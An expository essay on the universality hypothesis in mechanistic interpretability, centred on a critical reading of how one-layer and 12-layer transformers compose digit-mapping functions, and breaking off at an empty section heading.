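# Explaining compositional generalization in large networks by studying small ones: the universality hypothesis

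## Compositional generalization, transformer layers and the universality hypothesis

Compositional generalization is correct performance on combinations of known parts that were absent from the training data. For example, someone who has separately learned to double a number and to subtract three can double a number and then subtract three without being taught the combination. Researchers have long disputed whether neural networks can do the same. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, they also want to know how the network does it internally. Large transformers are hard to analyze, so many researchers study a very small one, sometimes with a single layer, and apply the explanation to larger ones. They justify this with the universality hypothesis, the claim that different networks trained on the same or similar data learn similar functions, features and circuits.

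Two operations on strings of digits illustrate the problem. F adds 1 to each digit, with 9 wrapping round to 0. G multiplies each digit by 3 and keeps the last digit. Applied to 274, F gives 385 and G gives 612. A network might be trained on data that contains F and G, each alone and each combined with other functions, but never F followed by G. At test time, the input names F, then G, and supplies the string 274. The right answer is G(F(274)), which is 945. The order matters, because applying G first gives 723.

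Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained networks on puzzles of this type and formally defined compositional generalization. The input names a series of functions F₁, F₂, …, F_L from a fixed set and then supplies a string x. A model generalizes compositionally if its output equals F_L(…F₂(F₁(x))) for every such series. That is an ideal, and in practice they measure accuracy on random strings. The definition is demanding because N functions and L steps give N^L possible series, so ten functions and five steps already make 100,000. A network that trained on a hundred of these and gets the others right cannot have memorized the others. The main attraction of artificial tasks is that they allow this argument, which nobody outside the company can make about a commercial language model because its training data are generally unknown.

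### What a transformer layer does

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in the example above, digits and names of functions) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It first looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding, in a learned table. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum at each position to which every layer adds its output. The layers are grouped into blocks, each made of an attention layer and an MLP layer. If h is the vector at some position before a block, and a and m are the outputs of the block's attention and MLP layers at that position, the vector after the block is h + a + m. In this literature, a "one-layer transformer" means a transformer with one block, even though a block contains two layers.

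The attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors from that position and all earlier ones, and converts the match scores into weights that sum to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions and writes the result into the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, while a separate set of matrices determines what information it moves. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It applies a linear map, then a nonlinear function to each resulting number, then another linear map.

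After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. One run from embedding to unembedding is called a forward pass and yields one token. To produce a longer answer, the model appends that token to its input and runs again.

The number of blocks affects what a transformer can compute. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers without MLP layers, starting with the simplest. A model with no blocks can only predict the next token from the present one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer it can also draw on one earlier token at a time, so that an A earlier in the text makes C more likely after B. But the attention weights in a one-layer transformer can depend only on the tokens and their positions, because no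 earlier layer has computed anything else. Adding an MLP layer makes the single block considerably more capable, but within a forward pass information still moves between positions only once and is then processed once. The 12-layer transformer that Ramesh and colleagues used for most of their experiments repeats this cycle twelve times, and each block can use what the blocks before it produced.

A network that computes G(F(x)) in a single forward pass by applying F and then G must apply F in an earlier layer than G. A one-block transformer has no earlier layer, although it could in principle store the combined function as a single item. Adding layers is not always enough. Ramesh and colleagues observe that a network with F in an early layer and G in a later one can compute G(F(x)) but not F(G(x)), unless it has learned a second copy of one of the functions in a suitable place. Writing out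 the intermediate result removes this difficulty, because once the digits 385 are part of the input, the remaining passes need only apply G. A one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate results can therefore be a sensible model for studying composition.

### Features, circuits and ways to find them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal steps, or mechanism. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and its vocabulary. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Given the token "dog", a language model may represent "animal" and "pet", often as directions in the space of its activations (the numbers that its components output). A single neuron doesn't always correspond to a single feature. In one well-studied image classifier,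 a neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

A circuit is a set of network components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. The standard example in transformers contains an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after "Mr D". A head in the first layer records at "urs" that the preceding token was "D". At the end of the text, the induction head, in a later layer, uses this record to find "urs" and raises its probability as the next token. The induction head depends on the earlier head's output, which is why induction heads appeared only with two or more attention layers in the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues.

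The logit lens is a simple way to read predictions from an intermediate layer. A transformer normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final vector, but a researcher can also apply it to the residual stream at an earlier layer and list the tokens with the highest scores. Ramesh and colleagues use a version of this method. If the right answer first tops the list after a particular MLP layer, this suggests that the layer computed it. The method assumes that every layer represents information in the same way as the last one, which is not always true. In many of the earlier layers of BLOOM, a large language model, the top token is often just the input token. The method also misses information that is not itself a candidate for the next token, such as the fact that a passage is in French.

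Attention maps are another common source of evidence. A map is a grid of a head's attention weights, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can draw on. If most of the weight falls on the token that names G just when the network should apply G, the head probably fetches the name of the function. This isn't certain, because the map shows where the head reads but not what information it copies, and later layers may not use that information.

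The remaining methods interfere with the network. Ablation removes a component's activity, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures the change in output. Activation patching replaces the activity with activity from another input. In an example from Rai and colleagues, the researcher runs a model on "The capital city of France is", where it predicts "Paris", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the same sentence with "Italy", where it predicts "Rome". Finally, the researcher repeats the Italian run but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the French run. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the component carries information that is sufficient, to some degree, to produce the French answer. Patching in the opposite direction, from Italy into France, tests whether the component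 is necessary.

Only these interventions test causes. The logit lens and the attention map both record an undisturbed run, and a vector may contain F(x) in readable form even if no later layer uses it. An intervention changes one component while the input stays the same, so any change in the output must come from that component. In the digit example, one could take the activations that seem to hold F(274) = 385 and replace them with those from the string 510, for which F gives 621. If the output then switches from 945 to 863, which is G(621), the network does use the intermediate result. However, an artificial value may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the output may degrade for that reason alone. Zeros carry the most risk, but averages can also fail. If a component's activations lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, where no real activation lies.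 Activations from another real input, as in the digit example, are safer.

### The universality hypothesis

All of this yields facts about one network at a time. Extending them to other networks requires evidence, or an assumption, that the networks are similar internally.

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tested whether separately trained networks learn the same features. The researchers trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, varying only the random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the researchers found the unit in the same layer of a second network whose activity correlated with it most closely. Many units had nearly perfect counterparts. But 17% of those in the first layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, and this share rose to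 92% in the fourth layer and fell to 75% in the fifth. Some of the mismatch arose because the method matched units one to one. In the first two layers, a few units in one network could together predict a single unit in the other fairly well, so the networks seemed to represent the same small families of features but divide them differently among units. Prediction from several units worked poorly in the higher layers, for reasons the researchers did not fully understand. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes. They left comparisons between networks with different numbers of layers, or layers of different sizes, to future work.

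The universality hypothesis took its present form in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by researchers at OpenAI about circuits in vision models. They claimed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The third claim is universality. Olah and colleagues had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four image classifiers with quite different designs. They suspected that the hypothesis was true, but called their claims "deliberately speculative" and their evidence for this one "anecdotal". Better evidence, they wrote, would require characterizing a feature in several networks, showing that it is the same feature in each, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects it to its neighbours.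 Correlated activity is not enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will often respond to the same pictures.

They thought that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features and use it on every new model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope that these did not change every year. The wider idea that networks converge is still disputed. In 2024, MIT researchers proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Quanta Magazine (2026) describes as the idea that very different AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, later work at that university shows a more nuanced picture. That debate is about how models represent things,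 and two models could represent things the same way but use those representations differently.

When Ramesh and colleagues turn from their 12-layer transformers to one with a single layer, they write that networks of different scales trained on the same data "are likely to learn similar functions", citing Li and colleagues and the *Zoom In* essay. These two earlier works, neither of which concerns transformers, support the claim less than the citation suggests. Li and colleagues kept the network size fixed, and *Zoom In* compared networks of different depths only for a couple of simple visual features.

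The word "functions" is a further problem, because the claim admits two readings. A function in the mathematical sense is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and on this reading the hypothesis predicts that the small network and the large one will give the same answers. Anyone can check that without opening either of them. On the other reading the two networks reach their answers by the same mechanism. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, state the hypothesis this way, as the claim that different models learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks, and only in this form does it license an inference from the inside of a small network to the inside of a large one. The second reading does not follow from the first. Here are two ways to add 7 and 8 on a twelve-hour clock:

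- Go to row 7, column 8 of a stored table and read the entry: 3.
- Turn the hand from 12 through 7 hours, then through 8 more, and read where it points: 3.

The two methods give the same answer for all 144 pairs of numbers, so no test on pairs can distinguish them, even though one stores the answers and the other uses geometry. Networks do use the geometric method. Chughtai and colleagues discuss earlier work on small networks that add numbers modulo 113 (as if on a clock with 113 hours) using sines and cosines, which amount to rotations.

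Compositional generalization rules out the possibility that a network merely stored the combinations in its training data, since it would then have no stored answer for unseen ones. Several other mechanisms remain possible. A deep transformer that writes out its intermediate results might fetch the name of the next function and apply it within one block, as a one-layer transformer must. It might instead spread the same step over six blocks, or compute G(F(x)) internally while it is still writing out F(x). The output would be identical in every case, so identifying the mechanism would require intervening on the deep network's own activations.

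## How a one-layer transformer composes functions

The study by Ramesh and colleagues is the main example of reasoning from small networks to large ones. It dates from November 2023, and a revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. The researchers measured compositional generalization in a 12-layer transformer, then looked for its mechanism in a one-layer transformer. All results below come from the step-by-step format, in which the model writes out every intermediate result of a composition. In the direct format, where the model gives only the final result, networks trained on the same functions failed on unseen compositions.

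### The task

Each input consists of task tokens, which name functions, and data tokens, to which the model applies those functions. The data are strings of six tokens from a vocabulary of ten, so they can be thought of as digits. Every function is a bijection that applies the same lookup table to all six digits, and the table never maps two different digits to the same one. For example, if F₁ adds 3 to each digit and keeps only the last digit of each sum, it turns 274190 into 507423.

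There are 10! (about 3.6 million) such tables. Ramesh and colleagues used 20 of them, plus the identity function, which leaves the string unchanged. Because the tables are bijections, applying two in a row gives another bijection, and a random string stays random after any number of steps. A network that guesses therefore gets about 10% of the digits right at every stage.

The model receives five task tokens and six data tokens, then writes five results of six digits each. Each of the five task positions has its own four functions, 20 in total, and the identity function may appear at any position. The researchers tied functions to positions because skills in ordinary training data also appear in only some of the settings where they could be useful. They give the example of multiplication, which often appears in web text only for numbers of one to three digits.

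A composition is in-order if each of its five functions is at the position it belongs to, called its home position, and out-of-order otherwise. The displacement of a composition is the number of functions that are not at their home positions, except that the identity function never counts as displaced. For example, a composition whose functions have home positions (1, 2, 4, 4, 5) has displacement 1, and one that swaps the first two functions, (2, 1, 3, 4, 5), has displacement 2.

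With five choices at each position, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 in-order compositions. If any of the 21 functions can go in any position, there are 21⁵ = 4,084,101. Ramesh and colleagues give this as the number of out-of-order compositions, although it includes the in-order ones. Earlier work on a similar task had only 128 compositions. All of these are chains, in which each function acts on the previous function's result. In the 2024 version, the researchers explicitly limit their definition to chains, which excludes trees such as F₃(F₂(x), F₁(x)), where one function takes the results of two others.

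The main network was nanoGPT, a small transformer with 12 blocks. Each block had 12 attention heads and an MLP layer with 480 hidden units, and the residual stream was 120 numbers wide. Every training set contained 100,000 sequences, but the researchers varied which compositions the sequences came from. They tested the network on 1,000 random strings for each composition and measured the share of correct digits in the final result.

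### Which compositions the 12-layer network could compute

The network needed training on very few compositions. The table gives the average accuracy that Ramesh and colleagues measured over all 3,125 in-order compositions. A "single function" is a sequence in which at most one of the five task tokens names a function other than the identity.

| Compositions in the training data | Accuracy on in-order compositions |
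|---|---|
| 21 single functions | 14% |
| 21 single functions and 5 random compositions | 76% |
| 21 single functions and 10 random compositions | 93% |
| 25 random compositions | 75% |
| 50 random compositions | 98% |
| 100 random compositions | 100% |

The averages include the training compositions, but these are at most 3% of the total and make little difference. Ramesh and colleagues describe the result as almost perfect generalization from 30 to 100 compositions. This slightly overstates the results near the lower end of that range, which varied between experiments. In a second series, 25 random compositions gave 92.8% instead of 75%, and 60 gave 95.3% where 45 had given 99.8%. Part of the variation may come from which compositions were in the training data.

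A network trained only on single functions failed to compose them reliably, although it had seen all 21. It was 100% accurate on single functions, 47% on pairs and 14% on compositions of three, and it did no better than chance on four or five. One possible reason is that single-function examples do not determine whether a function applies to the original string or to the latest result. If only the third task token names a real function, the first two steps just copy the string, so F₃ gives the same answer either way. A network that always used the original string would make no errors in training but would make them once it had to compose two functions. Training on pairs did not fully solve the problem either. The network generalized to most in-order compositions only when its training data contained compositions of at least three functions.

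The training data also affected the order of learning. When trained on single functions and a few compositions, the network learned short compositions before long ones. With 25 random compositions, it did better on long ones. This makes sense because a random sample consists mostly of long compositions. Of the 3,125 in-order compositions, 2,304 (74%) contain four or five functions other than the identity. With 50 random compositions, the difference disappeared, and the network used every function almost equally well.

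A network trained on 100 in-order compositions scored 100% on in-order compositions, but only between 10% and 13% when even one function was out of order. The test counts only the final digits, and one wrong lookup is enough to reduce the result to chance, so the network may still have done the other lookups correctly.

Adding out-of-order examples to the training data helped. With 21 single functions, 10 in-order compositions and 100 out-of-order ones, accuracy was 68% to 83% with one function displaced, and 48% with all five displaced. However, accuracy on in-order compositions of five functions fell from 88% to 74%. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that out-of-order composition may require a lot more data. In another experiment, where all five positions shared the same four functions, 50 random compositions were enough for 100% accuracy. The difficulty therefore seems to be using a function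 at a position where it never appeared in training, since changing the order caused no trouble when every function could appear at any position in training.

Other architectures do not necessarily generalize this way. The researchers also trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one token at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size memory. These LSTMs had no attention, so they could not go back to earlier tokens. After training on 50 in-order compositions, 7 of 12 LSTMs were more than 99% accurate on those compositions, but none exceeded 28.8% on unseen ones.

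For the published version, the researchers also tried a sequence in which each task token stands directly before the result it determines. LSTMs then reached up to 88.5% on all in-order compositions. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the second set of LSTMs trained on 100 compositions instead of 50 and the test included those 100. Still, the size of the improvement suggests that the LSTMs had struggled largely because they could not retrieve the right function name from far back in the input. Ramesh and colleagues point to the remaining gap and argue that distance alone cannot explain the failure.

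### A one-layer network built by hand

In the mechanism that Ramesh and colleagues propose, the attention layer also fetches the function name. They arrived at this mechanism by designing a network before they looked inside a trained one. They prove in Theorem C.1 that a one-layer transformer can compute every composition in a simplified version of the task, and the proof specifies the weights. The simplified task has three functions and one digit instead of five functions and six digits. The network also lacks the standard softmax in the attention layer and the standard normalization of the residual stream.

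The full sequence, F₁, F₂, F₃, x, F₁(x), F₂(F₁(x)), has six positions, and the network outputs the last result, F₃(F₂(F₁(x))), at position 6. The vector at each position has one part for the token and another for the position. The token part has a separate coordinate for each digit and each function. The position part holds one of three orthogonal codes. Positions 1 and 4 share one code, positions 2 and 5 share another, and positions 3 and 6 share the third. The design depends on this choice of codes, which gives each position where the network must apply a function the same code as the task token it needs.

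The attention layer computes

Attn(Z) = KZ (M ⊙ ZᵀQZ),

where the columns of Z are the vectors at the six positions. The matrix Q keeps only the position codes, so ZᵀQZ contains a 1 for every pair of positions with the same code and a 0 for every other pair. The mask M removes matches with later positions, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. K, which here does the work of a value matrix, keeps only task tokens and erases digits. Position 4 matches itself and position 1. Its own digit disappears under K, so the attention layer adds exactly one thing to the residual stream at position 4, the vector for F₁.

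Ramesh and colleagues compare this mechanism to an induction head, because both copy information from an earlier token. But an induction head finds that token by its content and depends on an earlier attention layer, whereas the head in the theorem finds it by position. The position codes are available from the start, so one layer is enough.

The MLP layer then works as a lookup table with one hidden unit for each pair of a digit and a function. For example, the unit for the digit 4 and F₁ can have a weight of +1 for the digit 4 and −1 for every function except F₁, so that its input is 1 if both match and 0 or less otherwise. The MLP's nonlinear function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero, so the unit is active only for that pair. When active, it adds the correct answer to the residual stream and subtracts the original digit and function.

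Suppose that F₁ adds 3, F₂ multiplies by 7 and F₃ maps x to 9 − x, always keeping only the last digit, and that the input digit is 4. If e(·) stands for the vector of a token, the residual stream at position 4 holds e(4) + e(F₁) after the attention layer. The active unit adds e(7) − e(4) − e(F₁), and the sum is e(7). The unembedding matrix therefore gives 7 the highest score. The model appends 7 to the sequence as position 5 and runs again:

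| Forward pass | Current digit | Task token copied by attention | Calculation stored in the MLP | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | F₁ | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | F₂ | 7 × 7 = 49, last digit 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | F₃ | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 |

The network can compose functions because it uses the same unit to apply F₂ to the digit 7 whether the 7 came from F₁, another function or the input. It stores what each function does to each digit, not the compositions, and with the step-by-step format it applies the functions one after another.

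With 10 digits and 21 functions, this lookup table needs 10 × 21 = 210 hidden units. Trained networks needed about 500 to do well. Ramesh and colleagues consider this close to their estimate and suspect that the extra units make training easier. But the comparison is loose, because the MLP layer in these networks always had four times as many hidden units as the residual stream had dimensions. A network with 210 hidden units would have had a residual stream of only about 52 dimensions, so smaller networks may have done worse because the stream was too narrow, not because they had too few hidden units for the table.

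### How well the design fits the 12-layer results

The design explains why so few compositions suffice for training. Each random composition includes one choice at each of the five positions, and the training data only has to include each choice at least once. Ramesh and colleagues compare this to the coupon collector's problem of how many random coupons a collector must draw to complete a set. They estimate that the required number of compositions grows in proportion to (F log F)/L for F functions in chains of length L.

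The in-order task allows a more exact calculation. A given choice has a 0.8 probability of not appearing in any one random composition. If the network could learn a choice from a single appearance, training on n random compositions would on average let it compute a share (1 − 0.8ⁿ)⁵ of all in-order compositions. This share is 57% for 10 training compositions, 94% for 20 and 99% for 30. In the second series of experiments mentioned above, the 12-layer network reached 44%, 86% and 96.5%. It learned almost as fast as a network that learns each function separately, which is good evidence that it did not treat each composition as an indivisible whole.

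Two other results fit the design badly. Single functions cover all 210 entries of the lookup table, so a network that learned the table and the position codes from them would have everything it needs to compose functions. Yet the 12-layer network reached only 14% after such training. The design shows that a solution exists, but training may not find it.

The out-of-order results are a bigger problem. The hand-built network handles every task token the same way, copying whichever token has the matching position code and looking up the result, so it would compute all 4,084,101 sequences, in-order or not. The 12-layer network trained on in-order compositions dropped to chance when one function was out of place, so it must have learned something narrower than the mechanism in the theorem.

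This could happen in at least two ways. At the third step, an attention head might attend to a token from the third group of functions rather than to the token in third place. Alternatively, the attention might work as in the theorem while the MLP layers apply a function correctly only at its usual step. Both variants give the same output as the hand-built network as long as every function stands at its home position. The token embeddings fit the first variant to some extent. When the training data contained only in-order compositions, functions that share a home position had related embeddings, which a head could have used to identify the group. This is only weak evidence, because a network can have such information without using it.

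### Inside the trained one-layer network

Ramesh and colleagues next trained a one-layer transformer on 50 random in-order compositions of five functions. It generalized to unseen in-order compositions regardless of the number of attention heads. They then fixed the task tokens, ran the network on 1,000 random strings and averaged the attention weights. At each step, the weight fell on the task token for the current function and the digit the function applies to. The pattern was the same for different choices of task tokens.

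This largely agrees with the theorem, but the trained mechanism has an additional part because the input has six digits instead of one. To turn 274190 into 507423, the network writes the 5 while it is at the last input digit, the 0, but it needs the 2, five places back. The attention layer must therefore fetch the digit as well as the function, whereas in the hand-built network the right digit is already in place. The trained network must also keep the 0 from interfering. Ramesh and colleagues say that their construction extends to several digits, and nothing here contradicts that.

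The maps also don't show how the head finds its task token. They come from in-order compositions, in which the third task token always belongs to the third group of functions, so a head that selects by place and a head that selects by group would produce the same map. Putting a function from the second group in third place and checking where the head attends would distinguish the two. The researchers report out-of-order accuracy for the 12-layer network but not for the one-layer network, so it is unclear whether the one-layer network has the same weakness.

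The trained networks' embeddings also resemble the theorem in that task tokens and data tokens lie in orthogonal directions, so the residual stream can hold a digit and a function at the same time without the two interfering. The task tokens have separate directions from one another, except for the identity function's five tokens, one for each position. This makes sense because those five all mean the same thing, and it is also why the table needs entries for only 21 functions.

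Ramesh and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure how often the top token was correct after the attention layer and after the MLP layer. In the one-layer network, accuracy did not increase after the attention layer but rose sharply after the MLP layer. They conclude that the MLP layer alone computes the function.

The conclusion is right, but the measurement adds less than it seems to, because a one-layer network has hardly any alternative. If the attention weights are the same for every input, as the maps suggest, the attention layer can only add up a contribution from the digit and a contribution from the function. The score of a possible answer c is then a(c, d) + b(c, F), where d is the digit and F the function. No such sum can handle two different bijections F and G. For a digit on which they disagree, F(d) must beat G(d) when the input names F, and G(d) must beat F(d) when it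 names G. Adding these two conditions cancels the a terms and leaves

b(F(d), F) + b(G(d), G) > b(G(d), F) + b(F(d), G).

The two sides are equal for digits on which F and G agree. F and G each produce every digit exactly once, so both sides have the same total when summed over all ten digits. This contradicts the inequality. The attention layer alone therefore cannot apply the functions, and the MLP layer has to.

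The division of labour in the one-layer network, where attention fetches and the MLP applies, follows almost entirely from having a single layer. In a deeper network, attention layers can read vectors that earlier MLP layers have processed, so the argument above no longer applies. A deep network may still divide the work in the same way, but the one-layer network gives little reason to expect it.

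### From one layer to twelve

Ramesh and colleagues chose a single layer because it is difficult to find a clear pattern in the attention maps of their 12-layer transformer, which has 144 heads. They cite the universality hypothesis to justify the smaller network, and add in a footnote that they used a deeper network in most experiments to get the best performance in the direct format.

The researchers applied the logit lens after every attention and MLP layer in the 12-layer network and averaged the accuracy over 200 compositions. Accuracy was low for most of the network and rose in the last few layers, with sharp increases after MLP layers. They repeated the measurement in networks of 15 depths, from 1 to 60 layers. In most of them, accuracy rose in the second half, and the rise was more gradual in deeper networks.

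The study is inconsistent about where the sharp increases occur. The main text and the discussion in the appendix place them after MLP layers, but the caption of the figure that covers the 15 depths places them after attention layers, even in the published version. The caption is probably wrong. It may be left over from an earlier interpretation, since *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, the first version of the study by Ramesh, Khona and colleagues, emphasized the attention layers in the second half of the network. This measurement connects the one-layer network to the deeper ones, so the curves are worth checking before relying on that connection.

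Even if the increases do come after MLP layers, earlier layers may have already computed the answer, with a late MLP layer only making it readable. The shape of the curves is compatible with the mechanism in the theorem and with several others.

Ramesh and colleagues expect the 12-layer network to differ from the one-layer network. They suspect that in deeper networks the functions "are now distributed across the model layers". On their hypothesis, each MLP layer holds some of the functions. The attention heads in a block determine whether the input requires a function that the block holds, and if so, they pass the data through it. For instance, block 9 might add 3, while block 11 multiplies by 7. When the current step is to add 3, block 9 would change the digit and block 11 would leave it alone.

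The two networks resemble each other less closely than the universality hypothesis would suggest. In the one-layer network, attention passes the function's name to a single table that contains every function, whereas in the proposed 12-layer mechanism, attention selects which of several tables to use. In both, attention selects and MLP layers compute, so the general description in the study's abstract would fit either one. But someone who wanted to disable one function, or predict which functions would fail together, would need a different explanation for each network.

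The 12-layer network has room for other arrangements. Its MLP layers have 12 × 480 = 5,760 hidden units, about 27 times the 210 that the lookup table requires. It could store the table several times, divide it among blocks or build up each answer gradually. In the step-by-step format, the task does not favour any of these over the others.

The evidence that networks of different depths are similar inside is limited. Their token embeddings looked alike, with the same separation between task tokens and data tokens, but embeddings are only the first stage of the network, and their structure follows closely from the tokens' roles in the data. Performance also varied with depth. With 50 training compositions, accuracy fell in very deep networks, which the researchers attribute to difficulties in training them.

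The gradual increase in deeper networks is consistent with different functions taking effect in different blocks. If "add 3" takes effect in block 9 and "multiply by 7" in block 11, each function's curve would jump suddenly, and the average over many compositions would rise in stages. But the average would look much the same if every function took effect gradually over several blocks. Plotting a separate curve for each function would distinguish these possibilities without new training, because functions in different blocks should produce sudden jumps at different depths.

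Ramesh and colleagues ran no causal test on either network. Ablating the MLP layers of the 12-layer network one at a time would show whether one layer holds the whole table or different layers hold different functions. If one layer holds the whole table, removing it should damage all functions; otherwise, each removal should damage only some. Activation patching could test the role of attention. In the worked example, the digit 4 becomes 7 under F₁ and 8 under F₂. One could run the network with F₁, replace one attention layer's output with its output from a run on the same digit with F₂, and see whether the answer changes from 7 to 8. If it did, that layer would carry the choice of function. If no layer had this effect, the choice would have to reach the MLP layers by several routes, which cannot happen in a network with only one attention layer.

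## Four views of what a small network can show

Ramesh and colleagues explained how a one-layer transformer composes functions and used the explanation to interpret a 12-layer one. Whether this is reasonable depends on what a small network can show about a large one, and there are at least four views on that:

- **Transfer view:** the same mechanisms recur at every size, so an explanation of the small network also explains the large one.
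- **Family view:** general principles carry over, but each network implements them in its own circuits.
- **Direct-study view:** mechanisms may depend on size, depth or training data, so researchers should study the model they actually care about.
- **Laboratory view:** small networks are worth studying even if their mechanisms never recur in large ones.

These names are not standard, and some researchers hold more than one of the views.

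### The transfer view

The main argument for transfer is that small and large networks learn from the same data and consist of the same parts. The same regularities in the data therefore help both reduce their errors, and the same computations should be easy for both to implement. If data and architecture largely determine the solution, the random starting weights and the number of layers should matter little.

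The argument depends on the networks sharing an architecture as well as data. The LSTMs that Ramesh and colleagues trained on function composition failed on most unseen compositions, so they cannot have learned the same solution as the transformers. It is less clear whether a one-layer and a 12-layer transformer have the same architecture in the relevant sense. Both are made of attention and MLP layers, but only the 12-layer one can process a result further in later layers within the same forward pass.

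Olah and colleagues make a related argument, starting from the first layer of a vision model. Researchers widely accept that this layer learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would not be surprising if different models formed the same ones. And if the features in several layers match, it would be natural for them to connect in the same way. The argument gets weaker in later layers, because each layer increases the number of features a network could build. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, far more units lacked a close counterpart in the later layers than in the first.

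Olah was more confident in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He compared networks that process images to animals with similar anatomies and said that even with different datasets and architectures, "the same features and the same circuits form."

Small networks are also much easier to analyze, which is a practical reason to study them. Because of the residual stream, information can pass through any subset of the layers on its way to the output. A single block has two layers and therefore 2² = 4 paths. Twelve blocks have 24 layers and 2²⁴ paths, or about 16.8 million, even if all the heads in an attention layer count as one component. In a network with one block, the output of the MLP layer goes straight to the unembedding, so a researcher can see directly which tokens each hidden unit promotes. In a deeper network, a unit may affect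 the output mainly through later layers.

Small networks are easier to analyze, which is a good reason to start with them but not evidence that large networks work the same way. A careful supporter of the transfer view would treat the small network's mechanism as a prediction, test it on networks with other random seeds and more layers, and measure how much of the large network's performance it explains. Without that measurement, a researcher looking for one mechanism may find it and miss another that explains most of the performance.

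Applied to function composition, the full argument looks like this:

1. The small and the large transformer learned the same task from the same data.
2. Transformers that learn the same task from the same data learn the same mechanism, whatever their random starting weights. *(Supporters of the family view reject this.)*
3. Differences in size and depth do not affect which mechanism they learn. *(Supporters of the direct-study view reject this.)*
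4. Therefore, the large transformer uses the small one's mechanism.
5. A small transformer is worth studying if, and only if, large ones use its mechanism. *(Supporters of the laboratory view reject this.)*
6. Therefore, the small transformer is worth studying.

Premises 2 and 3 together amount to the universality hypothesis as Ramesh and colleagues use it, but either could be true without the other. Networks of one size might all use the same mechanism while larger ones use a different one, or mechanisms might vary from seed to seed, with the same mix at every size. The "only if" in premise 5 is stronger than a supporter of transfer needs, but without it, one cannot conclude that research on small networks is wasted if universality is false.

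### The family view

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. The strong version is that all networks trained in a similar way develop the same features and circuits. The weak version is that networks share underlying principles, but each implements them "in a somewhat arbitrary way". Their experiments on small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups led them to accept the weak version and reject the strong one. Ramesh and colleagues cite this study as an example of using small networks to understand larger ones, although its conclusion is a warning against relying on any single network.

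For example, all transformers trained on function composition might use attention to fetch the function's name, but some might find it by its position and others by its group. This would be consistent with weak universality but not strong universality.

Strong universality is easy to refute because it covers every network. The transfer view could hold even if only most networks shared a mechanism. Suppose that size makes no difference, and that a small and a large network each independently learn variant i with probability pᵢ. They then share a variant with probability Σpᵢ². If 90% of networks learn one variant and 10% learn another, an inference from the small network to the large one is correct 82% of the time, compared with 50% if the two variants are equally common.

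On the family view, the remedy is to study many networks. If a variant appears in 10% of training runs, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Chughtai and colleagues recommend "robustness checks" of this sort for anyone who wants to know all the mechanisms behind a behaviour. They suggest starting with MultiBERTs, a set of similar language models trained from different random seeds. Researchers could check whether these models all use the circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 small for working out which person in a sentence receives something. This would test premise 2 but not premise 3, because the models have different seeds but the same size.

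The long-term hope is to build the "periodic table" of features that Olah and colleagues imagined. Chughtai and colleagues think this may be possible even if strong universality fails. The table would list the features that networks can use for a task, and each network would use some of them. A researcher studying a new network would check which of these features it uses instead of starting from nothing. For the group tasks, the complete list is known from mathematics, and Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that they could enumerate every solution. Ramesh and colleagues offer no such list for function composition, and it would probably be long, because a lookup table can be divided among twelve blocks in many ways.

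Small and large networks might also share something more abstract than a feature. Olah and colleagues describe circuit motifs, patterns that recur in otherwise different circuits. In one motif, a network detects several cases separately and then combines them, as when a vision model recognizes left-facing and right-facing dog heads before merging them into a general dog-head detector. They think studying motifs may eventually matter more than studying individual circuits.

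Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) also defend a weak form of universality in *Successor Heads*. Their evidence is that language models of different sizes contain attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". They define universality in terms of shared internal representations. This is a narrower claim than the one about circuits, since two networks could represent a number in the same way and still calculate with it differently.

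The family view's principles risk becoming too vague to be wrong. For example, almost any transformer that composes functions will use attention to move information and MLP layers to transform it. A useful principle has to rule something out. The principle that each function is stored once and reused in every composition does this, because it would be false for a network that stored pairs of functions as single items.

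### The direct-study view

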